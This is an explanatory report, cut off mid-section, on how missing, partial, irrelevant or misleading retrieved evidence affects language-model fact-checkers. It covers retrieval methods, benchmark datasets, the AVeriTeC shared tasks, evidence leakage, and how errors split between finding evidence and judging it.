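# How incomplete and noisy evidence affects fact-checking by language models

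## What does a language-model fact-checker do, and how can its evidence fail?

A language-model fact-checker is a program that takes a statement, called the claim, searches for text that bears on it, and decides whether the text supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acts as the judge and makes this decision, called the verdict. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Full Fact check claims by hand. That work is slow and takes expertise, and Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2024) point out in *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* that the volume of misinformation makes it less and less feasible.

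Their survey describes fact-checking as a chain of tasks. Software picks out the sentences that make claims, drops those not worth checking and compares the rest with earlier fact-checks. It then looks for evidence, chooses the useful sentences, gives a verdict and writes an explanation. Most research concentrates on the middle of that chain, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes as two stages, retrieving the evidence and then judging the claim against it.

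Designers give the model passages found by a search so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date, and models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. The verdict then depends on which passages the model receives.

### From the claim to the verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, constructed a small example that shows each stage. The claim is "The founder of Acme was born in France", and it takes three passages to establish it:

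- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The first step is to write a search query. The simplest systems use the claim itself. For a keyword search, Pavlíček and colleagues' program converts the claim to lower case and removes common words, which leaves roughly "founder", "acme", "born" and "france".

Retrieval then ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match the query. The standard word-matching method is BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s. For each query word, BM25 multiplies a measure of its frequency in the passage, adjusted for length, by a measure of its rarity in the collection, then adds up the results. "Acme" is a rare word, so "Mira founded Acme" should rank high. The passage about Alder matches only on "France", which thousands of other passages in a large collection also contain. If the passage were "Alder is a city in Normandy",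 BM25 would not return it, because every candidate must share at least one word with the query, as *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) explains. A typing error in a word can also prevent it from matching.

Embedding-based retrieval compares meanings. A neural network turns the query and every passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs close together. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, measure closeness by the dot product of the two vectors. Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain". An embedding search can match these terms, which a word search struggles to do. Word matching keeps an advantage on rare, highly selective terms, which often include company names.

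Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the lists. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) compares two ways of merging. One rescales the two scores to a common range and takes a weighted average. The other, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists, where 60 is the usual constant. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 2/63, about 0.0317, which is slightly more than a passage ranked first on one and tenth on the other gets (1/61 + 1/70, about 0.0307).

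None of this solves the problem with Alder. The claim does not name the town, so a search that starts from the claim has little to connect it with a sentence about where the town is.

The next step is reranking, in which a slower model, often a cross-encoder, reads the claim and one candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This is too slow for a whole collection, because the program would have to run the model on every passage for each new claim, whereas it can compute the passages' embedding vectors once and store them. A faster search therefore selects the candidates, and the reranker scores only those. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline system for checking climate claims that has three such steps: BM25 selects 1,500 scientific abstracts, an embedding model reorders them, and a cross-encoder reads the top 150 and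 keeps five. A reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed. It also scores each passage separately (*Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, 2019), which is a problem for the Acme claim because "Alder is a city in France" looks irrelevant until one has read that Mira was born in Alder.

The program now fills the evidence packet, the limited set of passages the judge reads. Pavlíček and colleagues allow at most eight passages and 16,000 characters in total. Their judge reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, not enough information (NEI) or conflicting evidence. It also reports each passage's stance toward the claim, its confidence in that assessment, and how much of the claim the evidence covers.

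Some systems check the judge's reply before they accept it. This one accepts a supported verdict only if the judge marked at least one passage as supporting, with confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If the reply fails a rule, the checking program replaces the verdict with NEI, so a final NEI can come from either the judge or that program.

### One pass or several

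A single pass goes through these stages once:

1. Turn the claim into a query.
2. Retrieve candidate passages.
3. Rerank them.
4. Fill the packet.
5. Judge the claim against the packet.
6. Check the reply, if the system has rules for that, and issue the verdict.

Iterative search puts a loop in front of the judgement:

1. Search with the claim, rerank and fill a packet, as before.
2. Have the model read the packet and decide whether it settles the claim.
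3. If it does not, have the model name the missing fact and write a new query for it.
4. Search again, add the new candidates to the old ones and select a new packet.
5. Repeat until the model has enough or the system reaches its limit.
6. Judge the claim against the last packet.

Suppose the first search for the Acme claim finds that Mira founded Acme and that Mira was born in Alder. A single-pass system sends those two passages to the judge and stops. An iterative system can then search for the country Alder is in, a query that nobody could have written from the claim alone. The order of the queries also matters, because a system can search for Mira's birthplace only after a passage has supplied the name Mira.

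*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model answer as soon as it is confident, while other systems split the claim into sub-claims before they search. The search loop can itself cause errors. The system of Pavlíček and colleagues restarts selection from the original claim whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can push a needed one out of the evidence packet.

### Five states of evidence

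The evidence that reaches the judge can be in one of five states. The sentences below about garden tools, the shop and Belgium were added to the original example.

| State | What the packet holds | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. | Supported |
| Missing | Nothing | NEI |
| Partial | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. | NEI |
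| Irrelevant | Acme sells garden tools. Acme opened a shop in France last year. | NEI |
| Misleading | Mira founded Acme. Mira grew up in Belgium and holds a Belgian passport. | NEI, although the packet suggests "refuted" |

Sufficient evidence confirms or refutes the claim without further facts. If the third passage put Alder in Belgium, the packet would still be sufficient, but the verdict would be "refuted."

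When the needed passages are absent, the packet is usually full of irrelevant ones, because a search nearly always returns something. These passages are often on the right topic, which is why the retriever selected them. For example, the sentence about the French shop contains both "Acme" and "France" but doesn't show where anyone was born.

Partial evidence can arise at several points in the pipeline. The collection may not contain the Alder passage, the search may miss it, or the selection step may drop it. Researchers also create partial evidence deliberately. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) does this with questions and passages, either deleting a passage that the answer requires or replacing it with a distractor to keep the number of passages the same. A replacement leaves the packet partial and adds irrelevant material, a combination that is common in real packets.

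When evidence is misleading, the correct verdict depends on how it misleads. Every sentence in the table could be true, but the packet leaves out Mira's birthplace and encourages a guess, so the correct verdict is NEI. Suppose instead that a blog post falsely states that Acme's founder was born in Belgium. If the packet also contains the three true passages, the judge should return supported if it has good reason to discount the blog, and conflicting evidence if it has no such reason and that label is available. If the packet contains only the blog post, a judge that reads it faithfully will return refuted, which is factually wrong. Only doubt about the source or knowledge from elsewhere could prevent this error, because nothing in the text reveals it.

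Anyone who builds a test from such passages must decide what counts as the right answer. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) takes its true and false verdicts from PolitiFact's ratings of US presidential candidates and its passages from the discussion site Reddit. It classifies a passage as misleading based on how it affects a model's behaviour, not on a human reader's opinion.

### Four datasets

Four collections of claims recur in this research. Each records gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as settling a claim.

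*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, with evidence from the introductions of Wikipedia pages. Its three labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. About one claim in eight needs evidence from more than one page, so the Acme pattern occurs in this dataset. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives that county's population rank.

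*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims taken from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators wrote questions about each claim and answered them from web pages published, where possible, before the claim. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the dataset also includes roughly 1,000 web articles per claim for systems that do not search the live web. AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

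SciFact is a dataset for fact-checking scientific claims. For *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had experts and life-science students write 1,409 claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, and paired the claims with a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Annotators labelled each claim-abstract pair as supports, refutes or no information. For the first two labels, they also recorded a rationale, a minimal set of sentences that together justify the label.

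ClimateCheck checks claims about climate change, written in the style of social media, against scientific abstracts. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) reports that the first edition had 435 claims, rephrased as tweet-like statements, and 394,269 publications. The 2026 edition has 958 claims and 4,927 pairs of claim and abstract. Each pair gets a label (supports, refutes or not enough information), but the claim as a whole gets no verdict.

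### Unsettled is not the same as false

A judge that has read only that Mira founded Acme and that Mira was born in Alder should return NEI, even though the claim is true in the world of the example. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) formalize this in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, where NEI is a property of a claim together with a set of evidence. The correct label for the same claim can therefore be NEI with one packet and supported with another. A label of refuted requires evidence that is incompatible with the claim, such as a passage that places Alder in Belgium. Failing to find Alder on a list of French cities would normally not be enough.

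The line between a refuted claim and one with not enough information (NEI) is partly a matter of convention. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Many readers would call the claim refuted. The FEVER team advised labeling it NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let AVeriTeC annotators infer more. If a claim says that 50% of some group was vaccinated by February 1, and the evidence shows 33% on January 31, an annotator may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. A judge tuned to follow FEVER's stricter convention might well abstain on that claim.

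The NEI label in FEVER also covers all of Wikipedia. It means that nothing there would settle the claim, while the judge sees only the handful of passages in its packet. Suppose the Acme claim were labeled supported in FEVER, and retrieval missed the sentence about Alder. The judge would be right to return NEI for the passages it was given, but the benchmark would count that answer as an error.

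## How much accuracy is lost when retrieved passages replace ideal evidence?

If a benchmark marks a justified "not enough information" verdict as wrong, a low score does not show whether the search or the model's judgment failed. Researchers learn more by testing the same model on the same claims several times and changing only the evidence.

One comparison replaces the retrieved passages with the gold evidence. The rise in accuracy estimates how much accuracy is lost to imperfect retrieval. Another compares the judge's accuracy using the retrieved passages with the claim-only baseline, which is the accuracy of a system that sees the claim and no evidence. If the judge scores below this baseline, the retrieved passages have made it less accurate.

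A model's accuracy with retrieved passages is hard to interpret without also knowing its accuracy from the claim alone and with gold evidence. Suppose a model gets 60% of claims right from the claim alone, 50% with retrieved passages and 70% with gold evidence. Retrieval then falls 20 points short of gold evidence. Half of that shortfall is there because the passages make the model less accurate than it is with no evidence. Even gold evidence adds only 10 points to what the model could remember or guess.

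### How the scores work

Recall at K is the share of gold passages that appear in a search's first K results. The Acme claim has three gold passages, so a search that puts two of them in its top five has a recall at 5 of 2/3. A passage that nobody recorded as gold doesn't count toward recall, even if it would settle the claim.

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict. It can flatter a system when one verdict dominates, as "refuted" does in AVeriTeC. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each verdict one computes

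F1 = 2 × (times the system gave the verdict correctly) / (times it gave the verdict + claims that deserved it)

and then takes the plain average over all the verdicts. NEI therefore weighs as much as "refuted", however few NEI claims there are.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, the correct verdict is "refuted" for 70, "supported" for 20 and "not enough information" (NEI) for 10. System A labels every claim "refuted", while system B chooses among all three verdicts.

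| Verdict | Claims | A: given / correct | A: F1 | B: given / correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 70 | 100 / 70 | 0.82 | 56 / 50 | 0.79 |
| Supported | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 26 / 14 | 0.61 |
| NEI | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 18 / 6 | 0.43 |
| Overall | 100 | accuracy 70% | macro-F1 0.27 | accuracy 70% | macro-F1 0.61 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 also diverged when Usmanova and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B retrieved passages for AVeriTeC claims. The model reached 70.8% accuracy but only 43.2% macro-F1, and its F1 on claims with conflicting evidence was zero.

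Unlike plain accuracy, the AVeriTeC score counts a claim only if the verdict is correct and the submitted evidence is close enough to the gold evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in the first competition. AVeriTeC records evidence as question-answer pairs, and the score compares every submitted pair with every gold pair using METEOR, a measure of word overlap. An algorithm matches submitted pairs to gold pairs one to one to maximize the total METEOR score, then divides that total by the number of gold pairs. The evidence is close enough if the result is at least 0.25.

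Suppose there are three gold pairs and a system submits two, whose best matches score 0.5 and 0.4. The evidence score is 0.9/3 = 0.30, which passes. Without the weaker pair, the score would be 0.5/3 = 0.17, and the system would get no credit for the claim even if its verdict were right.

Two systems can rank differently by AVeriTeC score than by accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues ran two systems from the 2025 competition, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, on the AVeriTeC dataset. SANCTUARY had the higher accuracy (70.9% against 60.6%), but AIC CTU had the higher AVeriTeC score (53.6% against 22.0%).

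### Gold, retrieved and absent evidence

Usmanova and colleagues published the broadest test of both comparisons in August 2026. They used AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER, a dataset that pairs climate claims with sentences from Wikipedia. Their nine models were a random guesser, two simple classifiers that use only the words of the claim, two small language models (DistilRoBERTa and Longformer) trained on each dataset's claims, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the two competition systems. They ran both comparisons only on the Llama models, which date from 2024.

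| Dataset | Llama 8B: claim only → retrieved | Llama 70B: claim only → retrieved | Gain from gold over retrieved, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0% → 52.6% | 64.0% → 70.8% | +16 / +14 |
| SciFact | 46.0% → 46.3% | 47.0% → 47.3% | +19 / +18 |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6% → 28.2% | 53.9% → 34.5% | +14 / +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0% → 42.9% | 24.0% → 44.2% | +20 / +22 |

Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher with gold evidence than with retrieved passages. The gap was largest on ClimateFEVER, where a claim typically needs two to five passages, often from different articles, and one search rarely finds them all.

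Retrieved passages had much less consistent effects. They helped both models on AVeriTeC and made almost no difference on SciFact. On ClimateCheck, they lowered Llama 8B's score by 24.4 points and Llama 70B's by 19.4 points, with the prompt unchanged.

Retrieval is difficult on ClimateCheck. Its tweet-like claims share, on average, under 5% of their combined vocabulary with the matching gold abstracts, and BM25 put only 6.5% of the gold abstracts in its top five. A search based on a post about vanishing ice caps might return an unrelated paper on sea-surface temperature. The prompt tells the model to answer NEI when the evidence is insufficient, and Usmanova and colleagues found that language models' main error on similar data was answering NEI too often. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from sensible abstentions that the benchmark counts as errors.

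Another complication is that each ClimateCheck label applies to a specific pair of claim and abstract, so a label written for one abstract may be wrong for the abstracts that BM25 returned.

The published figures for Llama 70B on ClimateCheck also conflict with each other. With retrieved passages, its F1 scores are 0.62 for supports, 0.47 for refutes and 0.42 for NEI. These average 0.50, but the main results give a macro-F1 of 0.32. If a model always picks one of the labels, its accuracy is a weighted average of its F1 scores, with each label weighted by the average of its share of the model's predictions and its share of the true labels. Accuracy should therefore be at least as high as the lowest F1 score, or 42%, but the reported value is 34.5%. If the F1 scores for the separate labels are correct, the retrieved passages lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by at most 12 points and may even have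 raised it. Llama 8B's accuracy is compatible with its F1 scores, so its reported loss is more reliable.

On AVeriTeC, Llama 8B gained 21.6 points even though BM25 put only 12% of the gold documents in its top five. Retrieved passages that no annotator had recorded may have contained useful facts. The retrieved passages may also have made the model more likely to answer "refuted", the most common label, but this cannot explain the whole gain because its F1 on supported claims also rose, from 0.49 to 0.69.

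Gold evidence in AVeriTeC is also better than what a search would return. Annotators wrote the questions and answers with the help of the original fact-checking article. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, a claim then stayed in the dataset only if another annotator, who saw only those answers, reached the same verdict. For the gold test, Usmanova and colleagues joined the answers into one text. The gains of 14 and 16 points on AVeriTeC therefore reflect help with interpreting evidence as well as finding it.

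The two comparisons can't simply be added together because they use different retrieval methods. The gains from gold evidence are measured against passages retrieved with TF-IDF, a simpler word-matching method than BM25, which supplied the passages for the claim-only comparison. If accuracy was similar with both methods, gold evidence would have brought the Llama models to roughly 42% and 50% on ClimateCheck, both below their scores with no evidence. The shortfall would then have some cause besides poor retrieval, so better retrieval alone would not fix it.

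A search method that worked well on one dataset could also work poorly on another. AIC CTU's retriever put 73% of SciFact's gold abstracts in its top five, compared with 22% for TF-IDF. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF did better, with 13% against 7% for AIC CTU. SANCTUARY's accuracy fell from 70.2% on SciFact to 37.0% on ClimateCheck, where Longformer reached 61.8% without any evidence.

### The same test with a stronger judge

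A stronger model might cope better with poor passages. In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed frontier model from Anthropic. They also tried a FIRE-style agent, which can search again before giving a verdict.

| What the judge read | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% (51 correct) | 69.1% (38) |
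| Passages from one retrieval | 38.1% (24) | 60.0% (33) |
| Passages from iterative search | 47.6% (30) | 56.4% (31) |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% (55) | 70.9% (39) |

On AVeriTeC, accuracy is 49 points lower with a single retrieval than with gold evidence, a gap far too large to be chance in 63 claims. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. The claim-only results complicate that conclusion, because Opus 4.8 judged 51 of the 63 claims correctly without any evidence, and gold evidence added only four more. AVeriTeC takes its claims from published fact-checks, and the training data of a 2026 model may well include many of them, so its claim-only verdicts could come from memory.

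The retrieved passages then seem to have overridden what the model knew, which may be what the prompt asked for. A judge that reads three irrelevant passages and answers NEI has followed its instructions, but here its answer is marked wrong. The accuracy figures don't distinguish this case from one in which the passages misled the model. The next step would be to count how many of the 39 wrong verdicts were NEI.

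The search was also weak by current standards, since Opus 4.8 read the top three passages from TF-IDF. The 49-point drop shows how much worse a strong judge can do with a poor search, but it is not an estimate for a product with a modern search engine.

Iterative search recovered six AVeriTeC claims and lost two on ClimateCheck. The agent triggered a second round for only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the 55 ClimateCheck claims. The second round used eight passages instead of three, so the improvement on AVeriTeC could be due to the extra text as much as to the decision to search again.

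### Three years of competition results

The AVeriTeC shared tasks are competitions in which teams build a whole system, from search to verdict, and the organisers score it on hidden claims. The rules changed so much from year to year that the winning scores cannot be compared across years.

In 2024, teams could use any model. They could search the web themselves or use the knowledge store, a set of web articles supplied with each claim. The organisers had gathered these articles through Google, and the set included the gold documents. Twenty-one teams entered, and the winner, TUDA_MAI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

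In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) explain that they tightened the rules because closed models are expensive and nobody can reproduce a result once the provider changes the model. Teams in 2025 had to use models with openly available weights, run them on a single 23-gigabyte graphics processor, rely on the knowledge store and average no more than a minute per claim. CTU AIC, the team behind the AIC CTU system, won with Qwen3-14B.

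The organisers also replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the submitted evidence supports. The share must exceed 0.5, so if the gold evidence contains four facts, the submitted evidence must support at least three.

The 2026 competition, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), moved to claims that combine text and images. It also lowered the evidence threshold to 0.3, allowed closed models again and let teams search the web.

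| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,214, text | 1,000, text | 352, text with images |
| Models | Any | Open weights, one processor | Any |
| Evidence test | METEOR, 0.25 | Ev2R, 0.5 | Ev2R with image matching, 0.3 |
| Winner's score | 63% | 33% | 55% |
| Baseline's score | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Winner on NEI claims | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Winner on conflicting claims | 19% | 6% | 29% |

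Much of the fall from 63% to 33% comes from the new measure. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints the organisers' results under both the older METEOR version and the newer Ev2R version. The same answers from the 2025 baseline scored 50% under METEOR and 20% under Ev2R. Under METEOR, the winner would have scored 41% and finished behind the baseline.

The weaker hardware probably mattered less than expected. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-4o in the winning system, the score dropped from 33.2% to 26.9%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this is only a rough check.

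Systems did badly every year on the two rare verdicts, NEI and conflicting. The average score in 2024 was 6% on each, and in 2025 no system got above 10% on either. Teams had little incentive to improve these scores, because NEI claims made up only 4% of the 2025 test set and conflicting claims under 2%, compared with 72% for refuted claims. One 2024 team, Papelo, blocked its judge from giving either rare verdict because it chose them too often, and finished fifth of 21. The 2026 winner scored 29% on conflicting claims, but the test set contained about seven of them, too few to show real progress.

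Systems often returned supported or refuted when their evidence justified neither, so their low scores on NEI claims do not mean that they rarely lacked evidence. In 2024 and 2025, people read samples of the evidence that systems had submitted and gave their own verdicts. When the human reader chose NEI, the system had returned supported or refuted in 72% of cases in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Some of those verdicts will have matched the gold label, and plain accuracy would credit them despite the inadequate evidence.

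The competitions also made retrieval easier than it is on the open web. For each claim, the organisers built a knowledge store by running searches based on the gold questions and answers, which no working fact-checker would have. Akhtar and colleagues examined 20 claims and found complete evidence for six when they searched with the claim alone, nine with questions written by a model, 16 with questions written by annotators, and 19 with the full procedure used to build the store. A system that did well with the store could do much worse if it had to search the web itself.

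Even when the right document was in the store, its text was not always readable. In 2024, Papelo found that the organisers' software had failed to extract one or more gold documents properly for 297 of the 500 development claims.

### Clues in the claim

A claim-only score may be high for at least two reasons. The model may have memorized the facts, or the claim's wording may correlate with the label. Simple classifiers help to separate these because they have no background knowledge and learn only which words go with which labels.

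In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, a classifier given only the claim's words beat random guessing by 26.7 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, 13.7 on AVeriTeC and 6.5 on SciFact. A claim's wording therefore helps predict its label much more on ClimateCheck, where evidence seemed to do the most harm, than on SciFact.

The ClimateCheck figure may be too high. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in the dataset, but its 2026 edition has only 958 distinct claims, so the larger count presumably repeats many claims, pairing each with several abstracts. If the same claim was in both the training and the test data, a classifier could recognise it from training. Such overlap would not explain the claim-only scores of the Llama models, which were not trained on the dataset.

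Memory is harder to rule out. Akhtar and colleagues note that Qwen3, the most popular model family in the 2025 competition, had probably seen data from the months the test claims came from. In 2026, Cao and colleagues split their test set at January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of the winner's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The winner scored 73% on the later claims and 53% on the earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it had relied on memory. Cao and colleagues suspect that evidence about recent events is easier to find. But there were only 22 later claims, too few to show whether memory helped.

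### Disputed labels and unrecorded evidence

The measured loss also depends on whether the dataset's labels are correct. Usmanova and colleagues had two reviewers sort 40 verdicts scored as wrong into model errors, dataset mistakes and debatable cases. Both reviewers attributed the error to the dataset or called the case debatable for 38% of the sample. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

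On this basis, Usmanova and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences under about five points. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the reviewers were language models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the sample was only 40 cases. The gains of 14 to 22 points from gold evidence are well above this threshold, though many of the gaps between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard are smaller than five points.

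Human annotators also disagree about verdicts. Of the claims that Schlichtkrull and colleagues added to AVeriTeC for 2024, 20% needed a second round of annotation because the first two verdicts differed. They discarded any claim that still had conflicting verdicts after the second round. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier because it removes the most contestable claims.

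Gold evidence is also incomplete. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim about drinking in South Africa, which could be checked using either the country's rank for alcohol consumption (ninth of 53 African countries) or its average consumption (7.1 litres a person). Both facts support the same conclusion, but the evidence for each has few words in common. If the annotator used one and the system found the other, good evidence may be rejected under METEOR.

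Human ratings suggest that retrieved evidence is often relevant but differs from the gold evidence. In 2025, raters judged 79% of the submitted evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but said that 41% of it covered little or none of the gold evidence. Low coverage can mean that the system missed something, or only that it found a different source.

Automatic measures have become somewhat better at telling good evidence from bad. In 2024, METEOR scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of coverage (0.005). One submission scored highly because its wording was similar to the gold evidence, even though its numbers contradicted that evidence. With Ev2R, the correlation rose to 0.40. For the image claims of 2026 it was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. An AVeriTeC score is therefore useful for comparing systems overall, but it does not reliably show whether a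 particular claim had adequate evidence.

### Evidence that gives away the verdict

Retrieved evidence can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. If a search returns an article in which a journalist has already checked the claim, the judge only has to copy the conclusion. Researchers call this leakage. Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych raised the problem in their 2022 paper *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. When a false claim is new, nobody may yet have published anything that refutes it, so a system tested with later articles has help it would lack in real use.

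AVeriTeC's designers tried to prevent leaks by accepting only evidence from before the date of the claim. During the 2024 competition, however, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discovered that the knowledge store contained human fact-checks of some claims in the second half of the dataset. They removed these articles and opened a new evaluation page, but the published 2024 results come from the version that still included them.

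*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) introduces Politi-Fact-Only, a dataset for measuring how much text that reveals the verdict or interprets the facts helps models. It pairs 2,982 PolitiFact claims with their fact-checking articles, from which annotators removed all such text by hand. In an article about a photograph that supposedly showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana, they kept the sentence that names the photographer and says the picture was taken in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2021, but deleted the statement that people were mischaracterising it.

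Filtering removed 17.8% of the text overall, 25% for false claims and 10% for true ones, so even the amount of commentary was a clue to the verdict. Shukla and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the articles before and after filtering. The July 2025 version of their paper reports an average drop of 22% in macro-F1, but the version presented at a conference that November reports 11.39%, so the size of the effect is unsettled.

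Part of the drop has causes other than leakage. The deleted commentary included sentences that connected facts, and a model reading the filtered text has to make those connections itself. Shukla and colleagues removed 18 claims that could no longer be settled from the remaining text, and some of the claims they kept may have become harder to check.

The same issue affects a more optimistic result in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which tested commercial chatbots on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. The models did well when they had a curated database of fact-checks, and the paper urges caution about relying on them without one, even when they can reason at length and search the web. But the database consists of PolitiFact's own articles, including the one about the claim being checked. A good system should find that article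 when an old rumour resurfaces, but no such article exists yet for a new claim.

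## Does the fault lie in finding the evidence or in judging it?

A wrong verdict can come from a packet that lacked the needed passages, or from a misreading of a packet that had them. A simple identity splits a system's accuracy along that line:

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

Here r is the share of claims whose packet is complete, a₁ is the judge's accuracy on complete packets, and a₀ is its accuracy on incomplete ones. Suppose r = 0.8, a₁ = 0.9 and a₀ = 0.4. The system's accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. If a better search halves the share of incomplete packets, so that r = 0.9, accuracy rises to 0.85. If a better judge instead halves the errors on complete packets, so that a₁ = 0.95, accuracy rises to 0.84.

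The two improvements raise accuracy by about the same amount here, but the balance depends on r. Each point added to r raises accuracy by a₁ − a₀ points, while each point added to a₁ raises it by only r points. Better judgement of complete packets therefore barely helps if one packet in ten is complete, and better search can add almost nothing if nearly all of them already are.

The identity is exact for any single run. It correctly predicts the effect of changing one number only if the other two stay the same. They may not, because claims whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to judge.

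### Following the evidence to the judge

None of the three numbers can be calculated from an overall accuracy score. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues published an experiment that comes close to measuring them. They saved every packet and compared it with the gold evidence.

The study used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (whose claims were written to be difficult for machines) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, compressed to about four bits per weight. It ran at temperature zero, so it always picked its most probable next token. The basic system made a single pass with hybrid retrieval and a reranker.

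The team checked every claim twice, against a small store and a full one:

| | Small store | Full store |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 46 annotated passages | 20.8 million Wikipedia passages |
| FEVER 2.0 | 52 annotated passages | The same Wikipedia passages |
| AVeriTeC | 1 to 10 annotators' question-answer pairs per claim | About 100,000 to 2 million passages from archived web pages per claim |

Each search returns up to 40 candidates, which is most of a store with 46 passages. In the small stores, retrieval can therefore cause almost none of the errors, and the rest must come from later stages.

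FEVER's annotators sometimes recorded several alternative sets of evidence for a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues counted recovery as complete if the packet contained every passage in at least one set, so two of the three Acme passages would not be enough. They also applied this test to the store and the candidate list, which shows the stage at which a set first lost a passage. The 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI have no gold evidence, so the trace covers only the other 228.

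Complete recovery means only that the judge received what the annotators had recorded. It doesn't guarantee that those passages prove the label.

### Wrong verdicts on complete packets

In the small stores, 226 of the 228 packets were complete, but the system got 62 of the 228 claims wrong. In 56 of those cases the packet was complete and the final verdict was wrong, in four the judge's reply was unusable, and in two the selection step had dropped a needed passage. The share of packets that were complete, r, was therefore 0.99, and the share of complete packets judged correctly, a₁, was 166/226, or 0.73. Better judgement could have corrected up to 60 of the errors, while perfect retrieval could have corrected at most two.

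The system's accuracy over all claims was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% on this AVeriTeC sample. On balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts for each of the four labels, averaged, the system scored 57.6% and that program would have scored 25%.

The system's most common mistake was to return NEI for a claim that the annotators had marked supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the packet was complete. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the checking program replaced with NEI.

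One of the 18 is a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Retrieval found the sentence that says the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting. But it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the checking program changed the verdict to NEI.

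### What the validation rules cost

The program applies four validation rules. Two are the stance and coverage checks described earlier, and the stance check applies to refuted verdicts as well as supported ones. The other two are:

- **Conflict:** passages marked in opposite directions require a verdict of conflicting evidence, and that verdict requires such passages.
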